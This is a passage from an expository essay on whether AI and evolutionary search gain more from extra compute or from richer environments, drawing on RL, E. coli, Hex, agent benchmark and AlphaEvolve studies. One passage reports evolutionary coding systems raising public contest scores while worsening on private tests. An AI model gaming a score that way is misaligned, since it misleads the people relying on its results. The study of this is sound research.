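If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a very small change to a model should be able to hold it. John Schulman and colleagues tested this in 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, did as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. When the model learned from written examples instead, small add-ons fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity.

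By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, from its 5.3 million episodes.

The add-on had more capacity than it needed, so the experiment doesn't show how much information the model required. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the add-on much further. With only 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, the score reached 95%. Training on worked solutions with add-ons of the same sizes produced scores of only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on worked solutions forces the model to store irrelevant detail as well, while training on a reward separates the relevant information from the rest.

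Morris and colleagues' training run had 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so its 90,000 episodes could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Most of the improvement needed only 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is less than a quarter of one percent of that maximum. That is too little information to teach arithmetic from scratch, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Part of the explanation may be that this family of models had seen similar problems before, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge.

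Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether their answers are correct. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of one language model from different stages of its original training and trained each further on arithmetic problems. Some runs rewarded correct answers and others gave rewards at random.

| Stage of original training | Average gain, correct answers rewarded | Average gain, random rewards |
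|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Late in the main phase | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Start of the next phase, on selected data | not listed here | 26.8 points |

The 26.8-point gain came mostly from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to final scores between 59% and 77.5%. Picking the best of the eight by checking their answers would add at most 3 bits of information. The effect of random rewards is erratic. Across the twelve versions from the later phase, the average result ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

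Mao and colleagues also gave two versions of the model the same attempts with the same random rewards. The more advanced version gained 4.5 points on average from one set of attempts and 13.7 from the other, while the less advanced one gained 0.6 and 2.9. The environment was identical, so the difference came from the learner. This supports the third view's claim that a better searcher can do more with the same evidence. The mechanism is unclear, and Mao and colleagues allow that the model may only have learned to produce answers it could already work out more reliably.

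The early version in the table, however, barely improved even when its correct answers earned rewards. A model that nearly has an ability can gain it from rewards that carry few bits, but this one first had to train on much more text.

### New information and computed consequences

One argument that compute can't replace the environment is that information about what works has to come from outside. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives a way to state this argument exactly. If an environment has n situations with m possible actions in each, and every plan is equally likely to be the best, then knowing the best plan means knowing n log₂ m bits about the environment. In a maze with 20 junctions and two exits at each, that is 20 bits. A searcher that gets only a pass or fail after each attempt learns at most one bit per attempt, so it needs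 at least 20 attempts to be sure of finding the plan, however much it computes between them.

But a searcher with a map of the maze needs no attempts, because it can compute the route from the map. Mathematics is similar. Mao and colleagues note that when a problem has a unique answer, the answer adds no information, in the technical sense, to the question. The numbers 357 and 684 determine their product, but most people still need time to work it out.

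*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the classical theory misses this. The theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would immediately see every consequence of a set of rules. On that assumption, mathematicians learn nothing by deriving theorems from axioms, and the program AlphaZero learned almost nothing by playing board games against itself. Real learners have limited computing power, so a consequence they haven't worked out is new information to them. The paper calls the structure that such a learner can extract from data "epiplexity".

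They also show that a learner with more compute can extract more from the same evidence. They trained models on chess games in two formats, one giving the moves before the final position and the other giving the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game reached that position. Models with enough compute learned more structure from the second format, while those with little compute learned about the same amount from both.

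But computation doesn't always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. They compared three rules that took about the same amount of computation to run. One produced simple repeating patterns, which the models mastered quickly. Another produced output that looked random to the models, and they learned nothing from it. The third produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the models learned a lot from them.

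In another experiment, a model had to predict the row four steps later with some of the starting cells hidden. At best, it was left with exactly one bit of uncertainty for each hidden cell. Reaching that limit took exponentially more compute as the number of hidden cells grew, apparently because the model had to consider every way of filling them in. Compute let the model make full use of the cells it saw, but could not reveal the hidden ones, because no rule implied them.

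Many practical questions have hidden cells of this kind. Examples include the code of the silent lock and which of two designs customers will prefer. Whether a new drug damages the liver is a harder case. The laws of physics may imply the answer, but nobody has a complete enough description of a patient to compute it, so researchers have to run a trial. Better simulations could answer some of these questions without laboratory experiments, but their accuracy would still be limited by the measurements used to build them.

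Even when tests are unavoidable, a better searcher can choose more informative ones. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium and the compounds don't interfere with each other. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. A searcher that tests a mixture of half the remaining candidates each time gets about one bit of information from each result and needs at most ten tests. No searcher can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests unless it already knows some chemistry that rules candidates out.

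## Whether more search in a fixed environment keeps paying

Because we can't work out how quickly a real search improves from a limit on the information in each trial, researchers have run searches much longer in an unchanged environment and plotted the results.

### Sixty thousand generations on the same sugar

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor, and they have lived in nearly constant conditions ever since. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of food. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze live samples, which they can later thaw to grow an ancestor in competition with its descendants. They measure fitness as the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's.

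Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations in 2013. Both curves slow down over time, but a hyperbola approaches a limit and a power law doesn't. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the equations, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

- hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)
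- power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)<sup>0.095</sup>

| Generations | Time needed | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 60,000 | 25 years | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 415 years | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 415,000 years | 1.70 | 4.34 |

The power law fitted the data better than the hyperbola. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted fitness in later generations accurately, while the hyperbola predicted too little improvement. Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations and measured a fitness gain of 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law predicted a gain of 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%.

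The long-term trend doesn't seem to depend on how researchers define fitness. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated fitness from the 2013 data per daily cycle instead of per generation. The trend was the same, although the ranking of the twelve populations changed at almost every time point.

Fitness can grow without limit and still grow very slowly. Under this power law, ten times as many generations raise fitness by about 24%, and doubling fitness takes nearly 1,500 times as many. Lenski's essay *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces such a curve because lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and because a beneficial mutation helps less in an organism that is already fit.

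Extra mutations helped only a little. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, and they were the three fittest at every time point tested. But a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only several percent.

Sixty thousand generations are too few to tell whether the curve has no limit or a very distant one. The bigger problem for learning about intelligence is that fitness here just means growing faster on the same food. One population did gain a new ability. It began to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid from the start but that neither the ancestor nor the other eleven populations could use. Lenski and colleagues had to exclude this population because its new ability makes the standard fitness test unsuitable. The curve therefore leaves out the most striking new ability in the experiment, which the equation would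 not have predicted. The power law is good evidence that a searcher can keep getting better at a task it is already doing, but not that new abilities will keep appearing.

The environment probably also kept the gains in Lenski's experiment small. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* notes that some shorter experiments produced larger improvements. It attributes Lenski's modest gains to gentle conditions and an ancestor that was probably already well adapted to laboratories.

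### Hex and perfect play

Board games have a limit that researchers can reach, which is perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using AlphaZero's self-play method. He rated them on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 200 points ahead should win about 76% of games. He set perfect play at zero, using an existing program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

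On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. In the rising range, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones points out that a simple model gives the same figure. In it, each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds two-thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. Perhaps training on Hex amounts to collecting strategies in proportion to compute, though Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

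Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 took roughly 100,000 times as much. Even so, a 9 × 9 player reached near-perfect play in under three hours on one graphics card.

Jones also measured how well compute spent on training can replace compute spent during a game, where a player uses it to examine possible continuations before each move. Ten times more training let a player cut this search about 15-fold and still play equally well, until there was no search left to cut. The two kinds of compute were therefore good substitutes over this range, but neither could improve a player beyond perfect play.

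Beyond Hex, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also grows as a power of training compute in Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, at least over part of the range.

### Two video games

The results for Hex show what happens when performance reaches a ceiling. In a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents on two games in which performance was still some way below the ceiling. Starpilot is a space shooter, and Craftax is a survival game with dungeons. Both generate new levels from fixed rules.

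These are single-player games, so the researchers turned them into contests. Two agents played the same set of levels, and the one with the higher score on a level won that level. This gave each agent an Elo rating, with random play at zero. The researchers fitted a straight line to the best ratings at training budgets from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, then tested it at budgets up to 100 times larger:

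- Starpilot: Elo = 241 × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) − 3,186
- Craftax: Elo = 224 × log<sub>10</sub>(compute) − 1,987

At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the Starpilot result was 41 points below the line and the Craftax result was 44 points above it. At 10<sup>19</sup>, both were about 80 points below. The Craftax shortfall may be an early sign of slowing. With the model sizes given by the researchers' formula, the last tenfold increase in compute added about 123 points on Craftax, little more than half the gain the line predicts. But this is one comparison, and a poor choice of model size or training settings could also explain the shortfall.

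The agent was still far from mastering Craftax. It scored 54.0% after 135 billion frames of play, compared with a previous best of 20.6% after 4 billion. The straight line also depends on using Elo. When Zheng and colleagues fitted the average game score instead, their predictions were much worse, and in Craftax the line didn't even fit the smaller runs well.

Progress in Craftax was also less orderly than the line makes it look. At one budget a larger network did better than a smaller one, at three times that budget it did worse, and at ten times it did better again. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another didn't require a bigger network, and the smaller network could practise more on the same budget. The researchers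 doubt that one scaling law applies to every environment. They tested only one learning algorithm, though, so another might avoid the problem.

### Language models and a fixed set of problems

With language models, the usual measure is the share of problems solved, which can't rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study the shape of the approach. They trained mainly on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through it many times, and held back 1,000 problems for testing. They fitted this curve to the results:

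R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>)/(1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the share of test problems solved after compute C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start. A is the plateau, C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 in one set of runs with ScaleRL, the recipe the researchers recommend. At that value, a model reaches 50% of the possible gain at C<sub>mid</sub>, 80% at twice that compute and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase in compute adds less than 1% of the possible gain.

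In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and results over the next 50,000 closely matched its predictions.

However, the plateau is not a ceiling in the sense used for Hex. In a comparison of training recipes, ScaleRL's fitted plateau was 61% of the test problems, so the remaining 39% could still have distinguished a better model from a worse one. Changing the learner moved the plateau even though the problems stayed the same. Using more precise numbers in one part of the calculation raised it from 52% to 61% in an earlier recipe. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model had a much higher plateau, and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the training compute.

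This is evidence that the searcher itself matters, and a clear case of a curve that flattens well below the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) divides the factors a little differently, saying that data, the quality of the checker and the model's design can raise the plateau, while the learning formula mostly affects how fast a model gets there. In Khatri and colleagues' early tests, changing the formula raised the plateau considerably, but it made little difference once they had improved the rest of the recipe.

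Later work casts doubt on how well anyone can locate a plateau in advance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that the fit can't reliably identify a plateau unless training runs long enough to reach it. For example, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* took the first 200 steps of two training runs and fitted each with a curve that plateaus and a curve that rises forever with the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve with no limit, while the run on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. The first run must also bend eventually, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

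Using more compute on each problem also stops being worthwhile at some point. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) studied how many answers a model should write per problem during training. The best number levelled off at a point that depended on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty.

### Agents working for a day or more

The studies so far used compute to change the searcher's genes or parameters. An AI agent can also improve during one long task while its parameters stay fixed, by keeping notes, files and a record of what failed. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, measures this on 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software, optimisation, formal proofs and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. Agents can test their work locally and submit it to a hidden judge for a score or other feedback.

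ByteDance's researchers ran five models from the first half of 2026 on each task three times, for 12 hours each time. They tracked the best score so far and averaged it over the tasks. The averages followed almost the same S-shaped curve as in ScaleRL, with time in place of compute and a starting score of zero. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours to within about one point out of 100. The same type of curve also fitted runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks.

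| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |

For Opus 4.8, the first doubling of time in the table added 6.7 points and the second added 4.1, so the gains shrank even per doubling. Every S-shaped curve fitted clearly better than a straight line against the logarithm of time, but several of them fitted about equally well. The evidence for slowing is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The researchers describe the fitted maximum as what an agent can attain over the range they studied, not necessarily as an absolute limit.

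The curve is also smooth only when results are averaged. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. In one run, an agent tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point.

A best score can rise through luck alone, because more attempts give more chances of a good one. The researchers therefore compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs, using Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate runs. The total search time was the same, but the continuous run did better because the agent built on what it had already learned.

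Using a better model raised scores more than allowing extra time. Opus 4.8 scored higher after two hours than GLM-5.1 did after twelve. Part of this lead may come from Opus's prior knowledge, so the researchers also compared models on 18 tasks where their starting scores were similar. On those tasks, a model released in April 2026 gained about eight times as much in two hours as one released in September 2025.

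### Searches with an exact checker

Mathematics provides fixed environments with checkers that are hard to exploit. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most and beat it on several. AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than programs that output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, so one compute-heavy call to a language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

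They also varied the number of parallel searches on one problem from 2 to 20. With more searches, they beat the published record much sooner but needed more calls to the language model in total.

On this fairly easy problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but running it many times was still the cheapest way to beat the record. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so more search apparently could not make up for a weaker model there.

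Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve and found that progress was usually uneven, in a pattern they call "jackpot-then-flat". Each run had 100 rounds, but the typical winning program was only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most of the other rounds led to dead ends. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

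Some of the gains were also false. In programming contests, the systems could see a public score, but private tests decided the result. On at least 30% of the problems checked, two of the four systems raised their public scores but did worse on the private tests. When a score measures only a sample of what people want, more search can keep raising it after real progress has stopped.

An exact checker prevents this, but someone still has to define a score that guides the search toward better solutions. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score is smooth enough to improve step by step, and sometimes struggles otherwise. They needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both figures may be right, since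 the second includes learning how to pose problems at all, while the first covers only preparing a single problem. Results also depend on the search system. *CodeEvolve* (2025), on an open alternative to AlphaEvolve, reports best-known results on several problems but clearly worse ones on a group where AlphaEvolve does well.

A search of this kind can also lead to a proof, but in one case that took other AI systems rather than a longer run of the same search. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on the finite field Kakeya problem, which is about how small certain sets of points can be, and it found a general construction. Deep Think then proved the construction correct and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

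### What puts the ceiling far away

The curves use different measures, but it is possible to ask of each what a large increase in search bought.

| Search | Increase | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 10 times the generations (6,000 to 60,000) | 24% higher fitness |
| Hex | 10 times the training compute | wins about 95% of games, until perfect play |
| Craftax | 10 times the training compute | beats the weaker agent on about 78% of levels, by the fitted line |
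| ScaleRL, with B = 2 | 10 times the compute at the midpoint | from 50% to 99% of the possible gain |
| EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 | 6 times the time (2 to 12 hours) | from 39.0 to 51.3 points |

More search in a fixed environment can keep improving results for a very long time if the best possible score is far beyond what the searcher can do. Getting from random to perfect play in Hex takes about 100,000 times as much compute on a 9 × 9 board as on a 3 × 3 board. Bacterial growth must have some physical limit, but the populations haven't come close enough to show it.

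It also helps if small improvements are rewarded at every level. A bacterium that divides slightly faster leaves more descendants, however fit its rivals already are. Pass-or-fail problems stop rewarding improvement once the model reliably solves them. ScaleRL permanently drops problems that the model gets right at least 90% of the time, which slowly uses up a fixed list.

An environment with fixed rules can still produce new situations. Craftax generates new levels, and in Hex and Lenski's flasks the competitors improve along with the searcher. This probably raises the limit on gains from more search, but none of these studies tested that by comparing a fixed list of situations with an endless supply under otherwise equal conditions.

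The most direct way to tell whether an environment has reached its ceiling is to put a better searcher in it. In Hex, no searcher can do better than perfect play. On ScaleRL's mathematics problems, a larger model went well past the smaller one's plateau, so the smaller model had not exhausted them. Similarly, one of Lenski's populations had the lowest fitness of the nine and the smallest gain between generations 40,000 and 60,000, although the others showed that much more improvement was possible on the same sugar. Lenski and colleagues think its earlier mutations had left it with few ways to improve further.

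Further progress can take a lot of compute even when the ceiling is very distant. Most of these curves rise with the logarithm of the search, so each equal gain multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. On the fitted line for Craftax, a gain of 224 Elo points takes ten times the compute, so three more would take a thousand times the compute of the largest run.

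## Whether richer or harder environments give more for the same computation

The curves for fixed tasks come from experiments that increased the search and kept the environment the same. The reverse experiment changes the environment and gives each searcher about the same number of trials. If gains follow computing power, results should differ little as long as every environment is good enough to learn from, but if gains follow the environment, results should differ a lot.

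### Rewards for simpler steps

Richard Lenski has also studied evolution in Avida, a digital world in which short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population from a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful.

Programs got extra processor time, and so could copy themselves faster, if they performed logic operations on numbers. The hardest operation, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits match and 0 where they differ. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 if both bits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the eight simpler operations take between one and four.

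In one environment, all nine operations earned a reward, harder ones earned more, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the operation EQU. In another environment, only EQU earned a reward, and none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tested more programs. Each tested about 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in the first environment, because their programs tended to be shorter and multiply faster.

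Zero successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so rewarding simpler operations could have raised the success rate as little as eightfold. The advantage is probably far larger, because 26 possible instructions in each of 50 places give about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> programs of the starting length, and without the smaller rewards, selection does not preserve partial solutions.

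EQU was equally complex in both environments, but the information in the reward signal differed. The first environment worked like the lock that displays the number of correct bits. Its designers built in their knowledge that the simpler operations were useful parts of EQU. They didn't have to specify an exact route, though, because no particular simpler operation turned out to be essential.

### Goals that keep changing

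An environment can also help by changing during the search. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) simulated the evolution of systems such as logic circuits and counted the generations needed to reach a goal. The goal stayed the same for some populations and changed every few generations for others.

Changing the goal helped most when successive goals shared subproblems. For example, one goal might be to report whether A differs from B *and* C differs from D, and the next might replace "and" with "or". A circuit that already makes these comparisons can reuse them for the new goal and only has to combine the results differently.

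Populations with changing goals of this kind often solved the problem in fewer generations than populations evolved only for that problem. The harder the problem was with a fixed goal, the greater the speed-up. Kashtan and colleagues argue that this happens because a population with a fixed goal gets stuck on a circuit that no small change improves. A new goal makes other circuits score better, so the population moves on. Changing the goal also favours circuits made of separate parts, which are easier to adapt.

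This benefit came from a particular kind of diversity, because the researchers chose goals that shared parts. Goals that changed at random would not help in the same way. Goals with shared parts also resemble the problems in human technology more than random goals do, since new problems often contain old ones, but the simulations don't test this comparison.

### The same number of attempts in more environments

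Bowei He and colleagues came closest to running this experiment on AI agents, in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained open language models to use tools for mathematics, software repair, websites, apps and search. They varied three quantities separately:

- the number of environments, where a new one has different tools, feedback or rules;
- the number of distinct tasks;
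- the number of attempts at each task in each environment where the model practises it.

For the first of these, they compared models trained in 8 to 256 environments. Every model practised 256,000 task-environment pairings, made eight attempts at each and received 1,000 updates. The amount of text the models wrote varied by less than 4%, and total computation stayed within 2% of the average. A model with 8 environments practised 32,000 pairings in each, while a model with 256 practised only 1,000 in each.

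Difficulty also stayed almost constant. Before training, the model's chance of solving a task at least once in eight tries was between 18.6% and 19.9% for every collection of environments, so any gain came from diversity.

Adding attempts takes more computation because the model has to write more text. Going from 1 attempt to 32 multiplied the text by 32 while the environments and tasks stayed the same. This comparison is the nearest equivalent in this study to using more compute in an unchanged environment.

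The researchers measured error as −ln(success rate), which is 0 when the model always succeeds and about 0.69 when it succeeds half the time. They modelled this error as a constant plus a term for each input, with a correction for interactions between inputs. Each term is proportional to D<sup>−α</sup>, where D is the amount of the input and α is its scaling exponent, so doubling an input multiplies its term by 2<sup>−α</sup>.

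| Input | Exponent | Share of its error removed by doubling it | Increase needed to remove half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |
| Model parameters | 0.30 | 19% | 10 times |

The first three rows are for a model with 8 billion parameters doing mathematics with a Python interpreter. The last row comes from a separate comparison of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The exponent for attempts fell to 0.07 or 0.08 when the researchers held text or computation constant for attempts as well. Environments ranked first, tasks second and attempts last in all 21 combinations of model, learning algorithm and type of work tested.

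However, the exponents are hard to reconcile with some of the success rates in the same paper. In a preliminary test on the same model and type of work, doubling the environments from 128 to 256 raised success from 30.4% to 31.2%, which cuts the error by about 2%. An exponent near 0.4 would predict a success rate of about 40%. In the same test, quadrupling the attempts from 2 to 8 added 5.2 points, while quadrupling the environments from 64 to 256 added only 3.1. The researchers claim only the ranking of the exponents, not their exact values, and this test casts some doubt even on the ranking.

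Direct comparisons at equal compute are better evidence because they don't depend on a fitted curve. In one, researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice with the same amounts of text and compute, but divided them differently among environments, tasks and attempts. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points, so compute alone did not determine the result.

### New worlds and new wrappers

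"More environments" can mean several things even within this study. For an agent that repairs software, the researchers distinguished three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A new bug in the same code base | 0.07 |
| Structure | Different editing commands or a different format for test results | 0.28 |
| World | A different code base | 0.44 |

The content figure comes from the mathematics setting, where the researchers kept the tools and rules fixed and changed only the random details. It is lower than the exponent for another attempt at the same task, so generating variations of one puzzle seems to be a poor way to make an environment richer. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' warning about puzzles that share a template.

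The mathematics setting has only one world, a Python tool server, so the headline exponent of 0.41 measures differences in structure. To separate structure from world elsewhere, the researchers kept the number of environments at 64 and moved the budget from variants of one world to different worlds. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Type of work | 1 world, 64 variants | 2 worlds, 32 variants each | 4 worlds, 16 variants each | 8 worlds, 8 variants each |
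|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 18.0 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| Apps | 28.1 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| Websites | 24.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 | not tested |

The tests for software repair and apps used code bases or apps that were not in the training set, so the models' gains carried over to unfamiliar environments. The researchers kept compute, the number of attempts and the number of distinct tasks the same across each row, so none of these can explain the improvement.

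The gains shrank quickly, though. In software repair, the first doubling of worlds added 4.4 points and the third added 0.9. Part of this decline may have occurred because each doubling also halved the number of variants per world. The experiment used at most eight worlds, so it can't show the effect of using hundreds.

Structural variety also runs out. The researchers' generator had four features with 4, 4, 3 and 8 settings, so it could produce only 384 distinct structures. To get more, somebody has to invent a new feature or find a new world.

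The study also varied how much information the reward signal carried. In some runs, the model received at least three checkable signals during an attempt instead of a single result at the end. This made each attempt worth about 1.4 to 2.1 ordinary ones, but did not change the exponents for environments or tasks. With an exponent of 0.11, even a 2.1-fold gain removes only about 8% of the error that depends on the number of attempts.

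That is a small effect compared with the evolution of EQU, where extra rewards raised the number of successes from zero to 23. The effect was probably smaller because the language models already solved some of their tasks, so they got a signal even without partial credit.

### Dividing a training budget

Bowei He and colleagues used these results to work out how to allocate a larger budget, which covers data production and can also go toward a larger model. For a tenfold increase in budget, they recommend about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.8 times as many parameters and 1.3 times as many attempts.

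They tested it by fitting the recipe to small budgets on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then predicting the result for a 14-billion-parameter model at a budget four times larger than any in the fit. The predicted success rate was 51.7%, and the actual rate was 51.3%. At the same budget, putting nearly everything into attempts gave 42.9%. Splitting the data budget equally among the three inputs, a rule adapted from ordinary language-model training, gave 47.3%.

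At the smallest budgets, all three ways of dividing the money gave results within about one point of each other. The gap widened as the budget grew, as one would expect if compute and environments are complements, because a few environments contain enough to learn to make use of a small amount of compute but not a large amount.

At the largest budget, the advantage from better allocation was equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. That is useful, but hardware and spending would supply the same factor in about five months if computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate given in Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast. Better allocation could outweigh years of compute growth only if its advantage kept increasing with budget.

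The ranking also depends on cost. In these experiments, generating an environment cost about $4.10, 23 times the $0.18 for a task. Where the model could also train in different worlds, structural variants and tasks had similar exponents, so tasks were better value. New worlds were the best value only if they cost no more than about $40 each, and a code base with working tests may well cost more. Barber and Denain reported far higher prices for the largest AI companies than those in these experiments.

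Synthetic data, meaning data that a program or model generates, has its own limits. The researchers mixed it with real data in different proportions and looked for the point where success fell 5% below that of training on real data alone:

| Synthetic input | Value compared with real data, in an equal mixture | Synthetic-to-real ratio at which results fell 5% below real data |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 71% | 9.4 |
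| Tasks | 54% | 3.4 |
| Attempts | 34% | 1.4 |

Their explanation is that running code exposes many errors in a synthetic environment, while a model that learns from its own attempts can reinforce its mistakes. These results suggest that some real environments are still necessary, though how far computation can go in producing environments is a separate question.

The largest model in the main experiments had 14 billion parameters, and nobody has verified the recipe on the most capable models. A larger model might need fewer environments because it can already handle more of them, or it might learn more from new ones. More importantly, all of this evidence concerns the diversity of environments, so it does not show whether harder environments are better than easier ones.

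### Making the same task harder

A test of difficulty should keep the goal fixed and vary the ability needed to reach it. Jing, Jiao and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents*. Their system takes an existing task for a computer-using agent and adds steps between the agent and the information it needs. In one example, the agent has to look up a link and prepare an export before it can see the evidence. A later version also makes it recover an index first.

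The required result stays the same, and an automatic check confirms that the agent can still reach it. Each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next, up to ten times. The researchers applied the method to 294 tasks from the benchmarks Claw-Eval-Live, Workspace-Bench-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

All six models tested did worse on the harder versions of all three benchmarks. On Claw-Eval-Live, Claude Opus 5 fell from 86.7% to 28.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 85.7% to 26.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell furthest, from 82.9% to 5.7%, though the system had used that model's failures to decide when a task was hard enough. Scores dropped by 12 to 19 points on Workspace-Bench-Lite and by 42 to 47 points on Terminal-Bench.

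Difficulty accumulated because the new steps depended on the old ones. On 15 tasks, DeepSeek solved 6.7% when the system had built changes on top of one another, but 93.3% when the system had made a single change to the original task. In another test on 15 tasks, removing the dependencies between steps raised success from 0% to 100%.

The researchers then trained three smaller models to imitate recorded attempts. One version of each model learned from attempts in ordinary environments, and the other from the same number of attempts in harder ones. Both versions then faced the original, easier benchmarks. These are their success rates, in percent:

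| Benchmark and training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval-Live, ordinary | 52.4 | 62.9 | 64.8 |
| Claw-Eval-Live, harder | 61.9 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Workspace-Bench-Lite, ordinary | 4.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Workspace-Bench-Lite, harder | 11.0 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| Terminal-Bench, ordinary | 5.6 | 14.6 | 23.6 |
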